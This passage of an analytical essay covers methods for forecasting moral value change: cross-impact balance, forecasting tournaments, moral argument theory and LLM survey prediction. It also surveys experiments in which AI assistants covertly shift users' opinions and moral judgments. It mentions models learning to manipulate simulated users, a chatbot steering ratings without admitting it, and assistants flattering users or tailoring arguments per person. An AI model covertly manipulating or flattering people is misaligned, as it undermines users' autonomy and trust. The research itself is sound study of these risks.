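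He admits that the model is overly simple and has only one technological driver. AI also does not belong to one corner of the triangle. A chatbot can strengthen individual intelligence by helping a patient question her surgeon, or weaken it if she stops thinking about her treatment. An analyst can use the triangle to name the possible outcomes, but would still need to know how people will use a system before saying which way it will push them.

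### Realistic possibilities

Danaher remarks that a world in which the pleasure of scratching one's knees is the only good may be possible in some thin sense, but should not concern us. Hopster, in *Future value change* (2022), tries to explain why. Hopster defines a real possibility as something that could still develop from the state of the world at a given moment. Nobody knows that state completely, so analysts have to settle for realistic possibilities, which are the ones they judge to be real on the best knowledge they have. A shift is realistic only if nothing rules it out and there is positive support for it, such as a well-understood mechanism that could produce it or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching world is not a realistic possibility because it has neither such a mechanism nor a precedent.

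Hopster also objects that Danaher relies on a static list of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health. Sustainability does not seem to reduce to any of these, and privacy has changed from a mainly physical notion to one largely about information. The objection is a little unfair, because Danaher's list ends with "and so on" and he counts new values as one of the three kinds of change. But Hopster is right that an inventory of today's philosophical theories will be too narrow. He wants analysts to ask instead which practices might gain or lose moral weight. English people, for example, condemned birth outside marriage until the early twentieth century and now attach hardly any moral significance to it. He expects new moral concerns to arise largely in response to the problems societies face, so those problems at least suggest where to look for them.

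This criterion is not strictly circular, because an analyst can apply it before the outcome is known, but it can support opposite predictions. Suppose an analyst in 1950 had asked whether saving resources for later generations would become a widely shared value. The replanting of German forests was a precedent. Shortages were foreseeable and societies tend to moralise their problems, so there was also a mechanism. But the analyst could have supported the opposite prediction just as well, by arguing that engineers had always found substitutes for scarce materials and that thrift would come to seem old-fashioned. Both predictions would have met the criterion, and one precedent looks decisive now only because we know the outcome.

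Hopster's criterion can also exclude too much. No earlier technology learned to change what its users wanted, so an analyst who insisted on precedents would have dismissed that possibility for AI. Language models have since learned to manipulate simulated users in experiments, which provides a mechanism. A shift may fail the criterion only because nobody has explained it yet, so a list of realistic possibilities needs a date and regular revision.

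Many value changes will count as realistic possibilities, so Hopster gives priority to those that carry serious moral risk. He takes this idea from climate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it highly unlikely that the Gulf Stream would be overturned this century, but he thinks this outcome is probably still a realistic possibility, and the damage would be severe enough to justify planning for it. He recommends first identifying the most harmful value changes, then checking whether they are realistic, and making designs adaptable if they are.

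This order saves a lot of work and is probably right for a developer with a limited budget. Its weakness is that people with present-day values draw up the list of harms. They would think of a public that no longer cares about privacy, but might not think of a contented user who now prefers delegation.

### Cross-impact balance

Hopster's criterion assesses possible shifts one at a time, but values, laws and habits depend on each other. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, tests whole combinations. *Exploring value change* (De Wildt and Schweizer, 2022) applied it to values in three steps. The analyst chooses the factors that matter and a few possible states for each. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor directly promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A computer adds up the scores for every combination and keeps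 those in which no factor is under pressure to change.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives the exact rule. Let *z* be a combination, with *zᵢ* the state of factor *i*, and let *Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)* be the score for the effect of that state on state *l* of factor *j*. The combination is consistent if, for every factor *j* and every alternative state *l*,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

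In other words, the other factors must support each state at least as strongly as any alternative to it. Ties are allowed.

An invented example has three factors, each with two states: the source of people's moral advice (other people or AI), the value they place on deciding for themselves (high or low), and the rules on AI advice (strict or loose). The table gives the effect of each state on the first state of the other factors. The effect on the second state is the same number with the opposite sign, because whatever promotes strict rules, for example, hinders loose ones.

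| State | Effect on advice from people | Effect on high value of deciding for oneself | Effect on strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from people | – | +1 | 0 |
| Advice from AI | – | −2 | −1 |
| High value | +1 | – | +2 |
| Low value | −2 | – | −1 |
| Strict rules | +2 | +1 | – |
| Loose rules | −1 | 0 | – |

There are eight combinations. In the next table, a positive sum favours a factor's first state (advice from people, high value or strict rules), a negative sum favours its second, and zero is a tie.

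| Advice, value, rules | Sum for advice | Sum for value | Sum for rules | Factors under pressure to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, high, strict | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | None |
| People, high, loose | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Rules |
| People, low, strict | −2 + 2 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Value, rules |
| People, low, loose | −2 − 1 = −3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Advice, value |
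| AI, high, strict | 1 + 2 = 3 | −2 + 1 = −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Advice, value |
| AI, high, loose | 1 − 1 = 0 | −2 + 0 = −2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Value, rules |
| AI, low, strict | −2 + 2 = 0 | −2 + 1 = −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Rules |
| AI, low, loose | −2 − 1 = −3 | −2 + 0 = −2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | None |

Only the first and last rows are consistent. In one future, people advise each other, prize their independence and keep AI advice under strict rules. In the other, they rely on AI, care little about deciding for themselves and see no need for strict rules. A mixture, such as heavy reliance on AI among people who prize their independence, does not last.

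Adjusting any one score by a single point does not change this result. But suppose an expert thinks that people who rely on AI come to miss making their own decisions, and so changes the score for the effect of AI advice on the value of deciding for oneself from −2 to +1. The sum for value in the last row then rises from −2 to +1, which favours a high value. That future is no longer consistent, so the first row is the only consistent future left.

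Weimer-Jehle's "succession" procedure traces what happens next by repeatedly moving each factor to the state that the others favour. Starting from the last row, people begin to prize their independence, then the rules become strict, and then people go back to asking each other for advice. (At a score of 0, the AI future would remain stable, but only because of a tie.) So whether the AI future is stable at all depends on one disputed judgement. Researchers can't settle that judgement with the calculation, but they can use it to identify which effect most needs measuring.

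### Voice assistants and gene drives

A careful reader could have guessed the outcome from the scores when there were only three factors. De Wildt and Schweizer's study of voice assistants such as Alexa had ten factors and 5,184 combinations, too many to assess by intuition. They examined whether owners would come to feel obliged to tell visitors that a device was listening. They called this sense of responsibility "sociality" and studied it together with privacy.

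Only 12 combinations were consistent, and they fell into two groups of six. In one group, governments enforced privacy rules at least moderately, manufacturers offered better privacy controls, visitors accepted the devices, and privacy and sociality both had low importance. In the other, enforcement was weak and both values had high importance. Because the model took enforcement as an input, it narrowed the future to two types but did not predict which would occur.

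It is also doubtful whether these are shifts in values. De Wildt and Schweizer treat a value as important when many problems are associated with it. But a household with good locks may worry less about burglary without caring less about its possessions. Similarly, privacy may have low importance under strong enforcement because regulators have dealt with the problem, while people's value priorities have not changed.

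Their other study was about gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild species, in this case to reduce the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes. They report 36 consistent combinations out of 3,888, although the states they list allow only 1,728. None of the 36 gives low importance to both public health and ecological stability, so they expect the technology to remain contested. This result is useful because planners tend to assume a comfortable future, and none of the combinations contains one.

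De Wildt and Schweizer consulted one expert for each study and filled in the voice-assistant scores from the literature. Since a single score can remove a future, the 12 combinations are best read as the consequences of one set of opinions. They describe the method as suggestive at best for prediction, and more useful for explaining how a change could happen. The method also represents an average person, so it misses disagreement between people and their influence on each other. It helps only partly with imaginative resistance, because the computer checks combinations that an analyst finds repugnant or absurd but cannot produce a value that nobody put on the list.

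Some of these weaknesses come from the labour involved. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a language model played five experts who debated Germany's energy transition and agreed on the scores. With 15 factors of three states each, the panel had 1,890 scores to fill in. It also rated its confidence in each score, and the computer varied the doubtful ones more widely over many runs. An analyst can then report how often a future stays consistent, which is much better than relying on a single table of scores.

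The method could be applied to values, but five characters played by one model will probably share that model's blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence. Ross and Ross warn that consistency does not guarantee a coherent story, and that the method does not model abrupt breaks with the existing system. Some moral revolutions may be such breaks.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Publishing a prediction about values can help make it true or false. Danaher gives the example of a society without privacy. People who like the idea can cite the prediction as a reason to relax the law, and people who hate it can organise to stop it. He replies that every study of the future has this problem, and that seeing a wider range of futures might make people react less hastily. His reply is a fair reason to continue the research, but a company or government can't use it to predict the effect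 of a particular announcement.

For AI advice, self-fulfilling predictions may be the greater worry. Jaeger's participants judged people more harshly for skipping a precaution if it was common, so a confident public prediction that everyone will soon consult an AI before hard decisions could help make doing so the norm. Companies that sell AI have a motive to make such predictions.

The invented example can illustrate the self-defeating case. Suppose that, with the original scores, society has reached the AI future and a published warning alarms legislators into passing strict rules. The combination is now AI, low, strict, and the sum for rules is −2, so the rules soon loosen again. The warning has no lasting effect because people who rely on AI and don't much care about deciding for themselves have little reason to support the law. If the warning also persuades people to value their independence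 highly, the combination is AI, high, strict, and succession leads after three rounds to the future in which people advise each other.

These steps have no dates and depend entirely on the invented scores, but they suggest that a warning could fail if it reaches only legislators. An analyst can also make a prediction less likely to be proved wrong by its own publication by stating it conditionally. For example, "If the rules stay loose, fewer people will value deciding for themselves" is not refuted if a government reads it and tightens the rules.

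## Can the direction of moral change be forecast?

Danaher's maps and cross-impact tables leave several futures open. To choose among them, an analyst has to forecast at least the direction of change. Researchers have tested such forecasts against survey data, and the results seem to conflict. Social scientists did poorly in two large forecasting tournaments, while a small group of researchers in Sweden has had some success predicting which moral opinions will spread.

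### The forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Collaborative ran two forecasting tournaments during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). In the first, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts of monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021. Every team received the same monthly US data from January 2017 onward and chose which of 12 measures to forecast. The measures were life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for Democrats and for Republicans, political polarisation, and explicit and implicit versions of three biases (against Asian Americans, against African Americans, and about gender and careers).

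The organisers scored forecasts by mean absolute scaled error:

error score = average miss of the forecast ÷ average month-to-month change in the earlier data

If support for a party had typically moved by one point a month in the earlier data, and a team's forecasts missed by three points on average, the team would score 3. A score of 1 means the forecasts were as accurate as assuming no change from month to month would have been in the earlier data.

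On average, the scientists scored worse than 1 in nine of the 12 domains in the first tournament and in eight in the second. In the first tournament, their accuracy did not differ significantly overall from that of 802 members of the public who were given the same data. The scientists were better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of gender–career bias, but not on the other eight domains. They outperformed all three simple statistical methods (the historical average, a random walk and a straight trend line) in only one domain in the first tournament and five in the second.

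The more accurate teams based their forecasts on past data, used simpler models, and tended to include people from several disciplines. They were also more likely to have published on the topic or entered a forecasting tournament before. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Most of these advantages were small, but the advantage of using past data matters for anyone who hopes to forecast from theory. About 40 percent of the forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament these were no more accurate than the public's.

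The pandemic made the forecasting tournaments an unusually hard test. The error score divides forecast errors during the crisis by the size of changes in a calmer period, so the forecasts look worse than they would in a normal year. Many measures jumped in the first months and then moved back towards their old levels. As a result, the forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the next six, although forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that social scientists could not predict a year of upheaval, but weaker evidence about whether they can predict slow moral change.

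### Why some moral opinions might gain ground

Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Kimmo Eriksson and Fredrik Jansson have developed moral argument theory, which is about slow moral change. They distinguish two types of moral argument. "Individualizing" arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, and the researchers assume that these matter to nearly everyone. "Binding" arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, and matter mainly to moral conservatives. The side of an issue with better individualizing arguments can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while its opponents can persuade mostly conservatives. The researchers call this an argument advantage.

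*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) measures the argument advantage of answering "yes" to a moral question. Participants were given a yes-or-no question and a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". They ticked the arguments that supported their own answer, and then the ones they thought people on the other side would use. For each individualizing argument, the researchers subtracted the share who ticked it for "no" from the share who ticked it for "yes". The argument advantage is the average of these differences, on a scale from −1 to 1.

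In an invented example with only three arguments, suppose 60 percent of people tick fairness as an argument for "yes" and 20 percent tick it for "no". The figures are 30 and 40 percent for harm, and 50 and 10 percent for liberty. The differences are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4, so "yes" has an average advantage of about 0.23. Men and women, young and old, and even supporters and opponents of an opinion give that opinion roughly the same score.

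A simple model shows how the advantage could change a whole society's opinion. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe a population of liberals and conservatives who occasionally hear an argument for someone else's opinion. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* its share in the whole population. In each step, a person has a probability *d* of hearing an argument. If it opposes her current view, it changes her mind with probability *s*, except that a liberal who already holds the advantaged opinion gives it up with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. The changes in one step are then:

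liberals: Δl = ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

conservatives: Δc = ds(p − c)

Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group holds the opinion. In one step, 100 liberals who reject it hear an argument for it, and 100 who hold it hear an argument against it. If *s* is 20 percent and *a* is 0.5, 20 liberals adopt the opinion and 10 drop it. Among conservatives, 20 switch in each direction, so their overall support stays the same at first. But the opinion now has more supporters, so everyone will hear arguments for it slightly more often, and conservative support begins to rise too.

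The model therefore predicts that both groups will move in the same direction, with conservatives moving later. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) point out in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* that US liberals and conservatives have indeed both become more liberal on a wide range of moral issues. Under this theory, unlike Inglehart's generational account, people change their minds during their lives, at a different speed for each issue.

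The assumption about persuasion has some experimental support. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Binding arguments could sway conservatives, while individualizing arguments could sway everyone. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results, so this part of the theory is plausible but not settled.

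### How the predictions have fared

The theory's first large test, in 2019, used US surveys from 1972 to 2016 on 74 moral issues. Nautilus reported that opinions more strongly connected to harm and fairness arguments had spread faster. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling contrasts same-sex marriage, which people support on grounds of fairness and oppose on grounds of authority and purity, with euthanasia, where both sides have powerful arguments and opinion has moved more slowly. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, a later analysis of 35 policies, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support.

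These studies explained trends that had already happened. To make forecasts, Strimling and colleagues added an estimate of drift to an opinion's current popularity:

logit(y at time T + τ) = logit(y at time T) + (α + β × argument advantage) × τ

Here *y* is the share of people who hold the opinion, and logit(*y*) is the logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*), which keeps forecasts between 0 and 100 percent. The same increase in the logit therefore has less effect on an opinion that nearly everyone already holds. An increase of 0.4 raises *y* from 50 to about 60 percent, but only from 90 to 93. The researchers estimated α and β from past trends across many issues, so they could forecast opinion even on an issue with no history of its own.

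They compared this method with assuming no change and with extending each issue's past trend. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error they reported). The last row shows the preregistered test.

| Forecast | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018, 63 opinions | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2014 to 2018, 63 opinions | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
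| 2016 to 2018, 63 opinions | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2018 to 2021, 60 opinions | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The eight-year result is impressive, but hindsight may have improved it. The researchers used opinion data only up to 2010, but the arguments were rated years later. By then, people may have found it easier to think of fairness arguments for the side that had won. The researchers have not directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

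The last row avoids this problem because Strimling and colleagues published predictions for 102 opinions before the survey results came out. The pandemic delayed the 2020 survey into 2021, so they extended the predictions by a year. The pandemic also forced the survey online, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. The new survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. The forecasts met the success criterion the researchers had set in advance, which was to beat the assumption of no change. But their typical error was only about 0.3 points smaller, and they did no better than extrapolating past trends.

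The theory correctly predicted the direction of change for 68 percent of the 60 opinions. Past trends were right for 60 percent, and random guessing would be right for half. But the opinions covered only 21 themes, and opinions on the same theme tend to change together, so they amount to fewer than 60 independent tests. The theory did less well on the size of the changes, accounting for only 13 percent of the variation.

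The theory's predictions were worst on questions about police violence, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate military rule. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had probably shifted opinion on these subjects. Without those 14 questions, the theory predicted the direction of change correctly 76 percent of the time and predicted its size better than past trends did. This suggests that the mechanism is real, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. A forecaster also cannot know which questions next year's events will affect, so 68 percent is the better guide to how the method would perform in practice.

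The same publication contains forecasts for every second year to 2030. In these forecasts, opinions with an argument advantage keep gaining support, and those with a larger advantage gain it faster. Strimling and colleagues expected the theory to outperform past trends from 2022 onwards, when the accumulated change would be large enough to distinguish from survey error. No published study seems to have scored these later forecasts, although several of the target years have passed. Scoring them would take little effort and would be a much stronger test than the first.

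The 2025 study extended the theory to 33 issues in 94 societies. Argument advantages came from a survey of 965 people in the United States and Greece, whose ratings agreed almost perfectly. In the preregistered analysis, argument advantage correlated with the change in opinion at 0.87 across 10 issues in 50 societies, and at 0.54 across another 15 issues in 14 societies. The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83. Across all the data, the correlation was 0.63. Acceptance of homosexuality, which had the largest advantage, also rose fastest, with the odds of a person accepting it nearly doubling each decade. Opinions moved faster toward the position with the argument advantage in societies whose people relied more on individualizing arguments.

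Preregistration prevented the researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, but this was not a forecast because the changes in opinion were already on record. One prediction also clearly failed, as support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell even though individualizing arguments favour it. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the growing number of migrants raised concerns that the theory does not cover, because it ignores changes in circumstances. This is a serious limitation for studying technology, because the contraceptive pill and the ventilator affected morals by changing people's circumstances, and AI may do so too.

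### Why the two results are compatible

Forecasters in the tournaments predicted monthly values up to a year ahead, whereas the theory's best results came from periods of eight years or more. A longer period can make the direction of change easier to forecast. Suppose support for an opinion rises by one point a year, while monthly readings vary by two points. Over six months the trend adds half a point, which the noise will hide. Over ten years it adds ten points, and even a crude forecast should get the direction right.

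They also predicted different outcomes. Life satisfaction, emotions on social media and support for a party can rise and fall with the news, whereas moral opinions on subjects such as premarital sex have often moved in one direction for decades. Argument advantage also can't be measured for an outcome like happiness. However, the tournaments also included attitudes to race and gender, and the scientists forecast gender–career bias fairly well, partly because it had been steadier.

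A forecast that failed in the tournaments might have counted as a success for the theory, because the theory only had to come closer than an assumption of no change and was also scored on how often it got the direction right. A team in the tournaments could predict the right direction and still score badly by missing the monthly values. Both sets of results also showed that past data helped, that simple trend lines were hard to beat over short periods, and that most forecasters did badly during the upheavals of 2020.

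For AI advice, this suggests trying to forecast the direction of change over a decade before its size over a year. Researchers could measure the argument advantage of the view that "a doctor who does not consult an AI is careless" by asking a few hundred people, without waiting for anyone to adopt the norm. Harm arguments probably favour this view if AI finds tumours that doctors miss, while liberty arguments may favour leaving the decision to the doctor. But the theory predicts the average of people's own opinions, so it could miss a norm that people follow because they misjudge what others think (pluralistic ignorance).

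### What if AI supplies the arguments?

The theory assumes that people encounter arguments through one another, which *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* describes as taking part in or observing discussions of moral issues. In the model, opinions with more supporters therefore receive more supporting arguments. An AI system that supplies arguments to millions of people could break this link, because its output need not reflect how many people hold each view. The rest of this discussion is an inference from the model, which nobody appears to have tested in this form.

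Suppose a fraction *m* of the arguments people hear come from AI, and a share *g* of those favour the advantaged opinion. In both equations, *p* then becomes (1 − *m*)*p* + *mg*. The table shows where opinion eventually settles if half the population is liberal, the argument advantage *a* is 0.5, AI supplies a fifth of all arguments, and an argument from an AI is as persuasive as one from a person. Experiments on AI persuasion can help to check the last assumption.

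| AI arguments that favour the advantaged opinion | Eventual support for that opinion |
|---|---|
| No AI arguments at all | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 20% | 61% |
| None | 42% |

An assistant that always presents both sides equally would stop the advantaged opinion from winning completely, because it would keep arguing for the other side after most people had stopped. An assistant that argued only against the advantaged opinion would reduce its support from 50 to 42 percent, even though it would still have better individualizing arguments. In that case, a forecaster who knew about the argument advantage but not what the AI was telling people would predict the wrong direction.

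The kinds of arguments assistants use also matter. If assistants mostly talk about harm and fairness, even to conservatives, change could speed up on issues where one side has nearly all such arguments. But a capable model can probably find a fairness argument for almost any position. If people accepted these arguments, that side's advantage would shrink and the long trends could slow or stop. An assistant could also give each person the kind of argument most likely to persuade them, such as loyalty arguments for a conservative. The outcome would then depend less on which side has better arguments and more on who controls the assistant.

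Flattery would instead slow changes in moral opinion in every direction. In the model, an argument for an opinion that someone already holds changes nothing. If people spent less time disagreeing with friends and more time talking to an assistant that agreed with them, *d* would in effect fall, and a forecaster who relied on past trends would predict too much change.

A developer could estimate *g* before release by asking a model about a few hundred moral issues and recording which side it argues for and what kinds of argument it uses, but *m* would depend on how people used the product. Researchers could also remeasure argument advantages every few years and revise the forecasts if the advantages had changed.

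### Can language models forecast opinion?

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how societies have changed, so they might be able to forecast changes in values. A first test is whether they can reproduce changes that have already happened. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus against World Values Survey data for 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. They placed each country on a two-dimensional map, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. They then asked the models how people in that country would answer the same survey questions.

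The models placed countries well, with an average error of 0.15 to 0.24 units on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. They were much worse at reproducing change. When the question did not mention a year, their answers best matched surveys that were, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced 45 to 68 percent of the movement.

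Nearly all the countries had moved in roughly the same direction, so a model could get the direction right by applying one general trend to all of them. To check for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's predicted changes and tested whether this worsened the match. Only Gemini's predictions reflected, to some extent, when countries had changed in every version of the test. Six countries had reversed course during the period, and the models reproduced four of a possible 24 reversals. Models that predict this way would do reasonably well while an old trend continued but would probably miss a turning point, which is when a warning would be most useful.

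Training can improve a model's forecasts. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on earlier waves of the survey and had them predict the answers of demographic groups in the United States in 2017 and China in 2018. The models were given each group's previous answer, and one version also used information about major events since then. The best results were about 31 percent better than the baseline on questions used in training and 34 percent better on new ones. But the models predicted only each group's most common answer, so the test can miss a large shift, such as a fall in agreement from 90 to 55 percent, that leaves the most common answer unchanged. The target years were also several years in the past, so the models' original training data may have included information about them.

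Larger models may improve more slowly at forecasting moral change than at other kinds of social prediction. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on several tasks. One was to predict Americans' answers in the 2019 wave of a long-running survey from the same people's answers since 1986. Accuracy rose quickly with model size on most opinion questions, but much less on this forecasting task. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the leading models are far more capable, so the slower improvement does not establish a limit on what AI can do.

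None of these studies tested a model on a change in values that happened after its training data ended. Researchers have used later surveys for other purposes. For example, *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a model whose training data ended in June 2024 to fill in missing answers in a German survey from early 2025. But a model can do that well by reproducing general patterns of opinion, without any information about what has changed. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) describes a design closer to what is needed, which compares models with yearly surveys from before and after their training data ended. However, those surveys of security staff cover matters such as tools and staffing, not values.

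In a proper test, researchers would have current models predict the results of the next wave of a values survey and would publish the predictions before the fieldwork began. They could then compare the models' accuracy with that of forecasts based on no change, past trends and argument advantage, and score separately the countries or issues where an old trend had reversed. The models would have to beat the past-trend forecast to show that they were doing more than extending the trend.

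## What do experiments show about AI changing people's values?

Before releasing a finished model, a developer could run an experiment to isolate its effect on people's values. Surveys can reveal a trend in values, but not the effect of a system that nobody has used yet. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to use the model and others to do something else, then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the cause. The comparison would show the direction and size of a shift, at least over the length of the trial.

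### Writing assistants and moral advice

Early experiments with language models measured opinions on single issues. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant's opinion showed up in their posts and in an attitude survey they filled in afterwards.

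Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those whose autocomplete favored testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward the autocomplete's position. The second experiment covered four other topics and had 1,097 participants. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see that individuals had changed their views. Warning people about the bias made no difference. Neither experiment tested whether the change lasted.

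Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and had not influenced them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests why, based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less for coming up with their own ideas. They still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

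Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it or pushes a stranger into its path. People's judgments followed the advice, whether or not they knew it came from a chatbot. Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgments people said they would have made without it also leaned towards what they had read.

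In that study, Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, but dropping people after they have seen the advice can undo the benefit of random assignment, for instance if people remember advice better when they agree with it. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced some decisions but not all of them, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

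All of these experiments measured an opinion or a verdict on one question, so they can't show whether anyone's values changed.

### A chatbot that argued against people's first answers

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change moral judgments directly. Their final sample was 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each event, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating without admitting it. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated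 the events once more.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. Ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was still present two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew stronger over those two weeks, but this seems to be a mistake about effect sizes.

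Cohen's *d*, the usual measure of effect size, expresses a difference in standard deviations. When the same people give ratings before and after, one common version is:

d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

The effect sizes (*d*) printed in the paper do not fit its other statistics. For the overall comparison between the persuasive and the unrelated chats, the paper reports a *t* statistic of 3.514 for 51 people, which implies a *d* of 3.514 ÷ √51, or 0.49, but the printed value is 0.181. Two weeks later, *d* should be 0.31, but the printed value is 0.413. For the separate directions, the printed values look like standard deviations, because dividing the average changes by them gives effect sizes that agree with the reported significance levels.

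| Direction and time | Average change in points | Printed *d* | Recomputed *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, at once (26 people) | +1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter, after two weeks | +1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| More lenient, at once (47 people) | −0.50 | 0.826 | 0.61 |
| More lenient, after two weeks | −0.67 | 1.052 | 0.64 |

The recomputed effects are still fairly large, but they did not clearly grow. People's changes varied more by the second week, which raised the standard deviation and therefore the printed numbers.

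The design also makes it hard to separate persuasion from regression to the mean. Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is a 6, but her answers vary by a point or two from day to day. If she happens to answer 8, the chatbot argues for leniency. If she answers 6 the next time, the chatbot seems to have persuaded her, although she has only gone back to her usual answer. Regression to the mean pulls high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions in which the chatbot was trying to move them. The average rating in the unrelated chats stayed flat, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up could cancel out in the average.

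Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the unrelated chats that followed a high rating from those that followed a low one. Right after the conversation, ratings had changed only where the chatbot had argued about the event (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness, compared with the matching unrelated chats), which is reasonable evidence that the immediate effect was real.

The check gives weaker support for the claim that the persuasion lasted through the following two weeks. In that time, high ratings from the unrelated chats fell significantly on their own, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues read this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But the two sets of ratings also moved closer together, so some of the apparent persistence may be regression to the mean. The paper does not report whether a gap remained,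 which would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both sets.

Two other findings also limit what the paper shows about values. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the people in the stories, although one might expect a change in participants' values to affect this. Participants also found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. But a person can like a persuasive speaker and still know what the speaker is doing, so it would have been better to ask participants whether they noticed.

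### Choosing the direction at random

A researcher can avoid the regression problem by assigning the direction of persuasion at random, so that it doesn't depend on people's first answers. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, and the other argued for whatever would have the best consequences overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

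Half of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that produces the best overall outcome, and the other half a similar act that does not. Someone who cares only about consequences will reject the harm only in the second kind, while someone who follows a rule against harm will reject it in both. The standard way to separate the two inclinations is:

outcome-based inclination U = share rejected when harm pays off badly − share rejected when it pays off well

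rule-based inclination D = share rejected when harm pays off well ÷ (1 − U)

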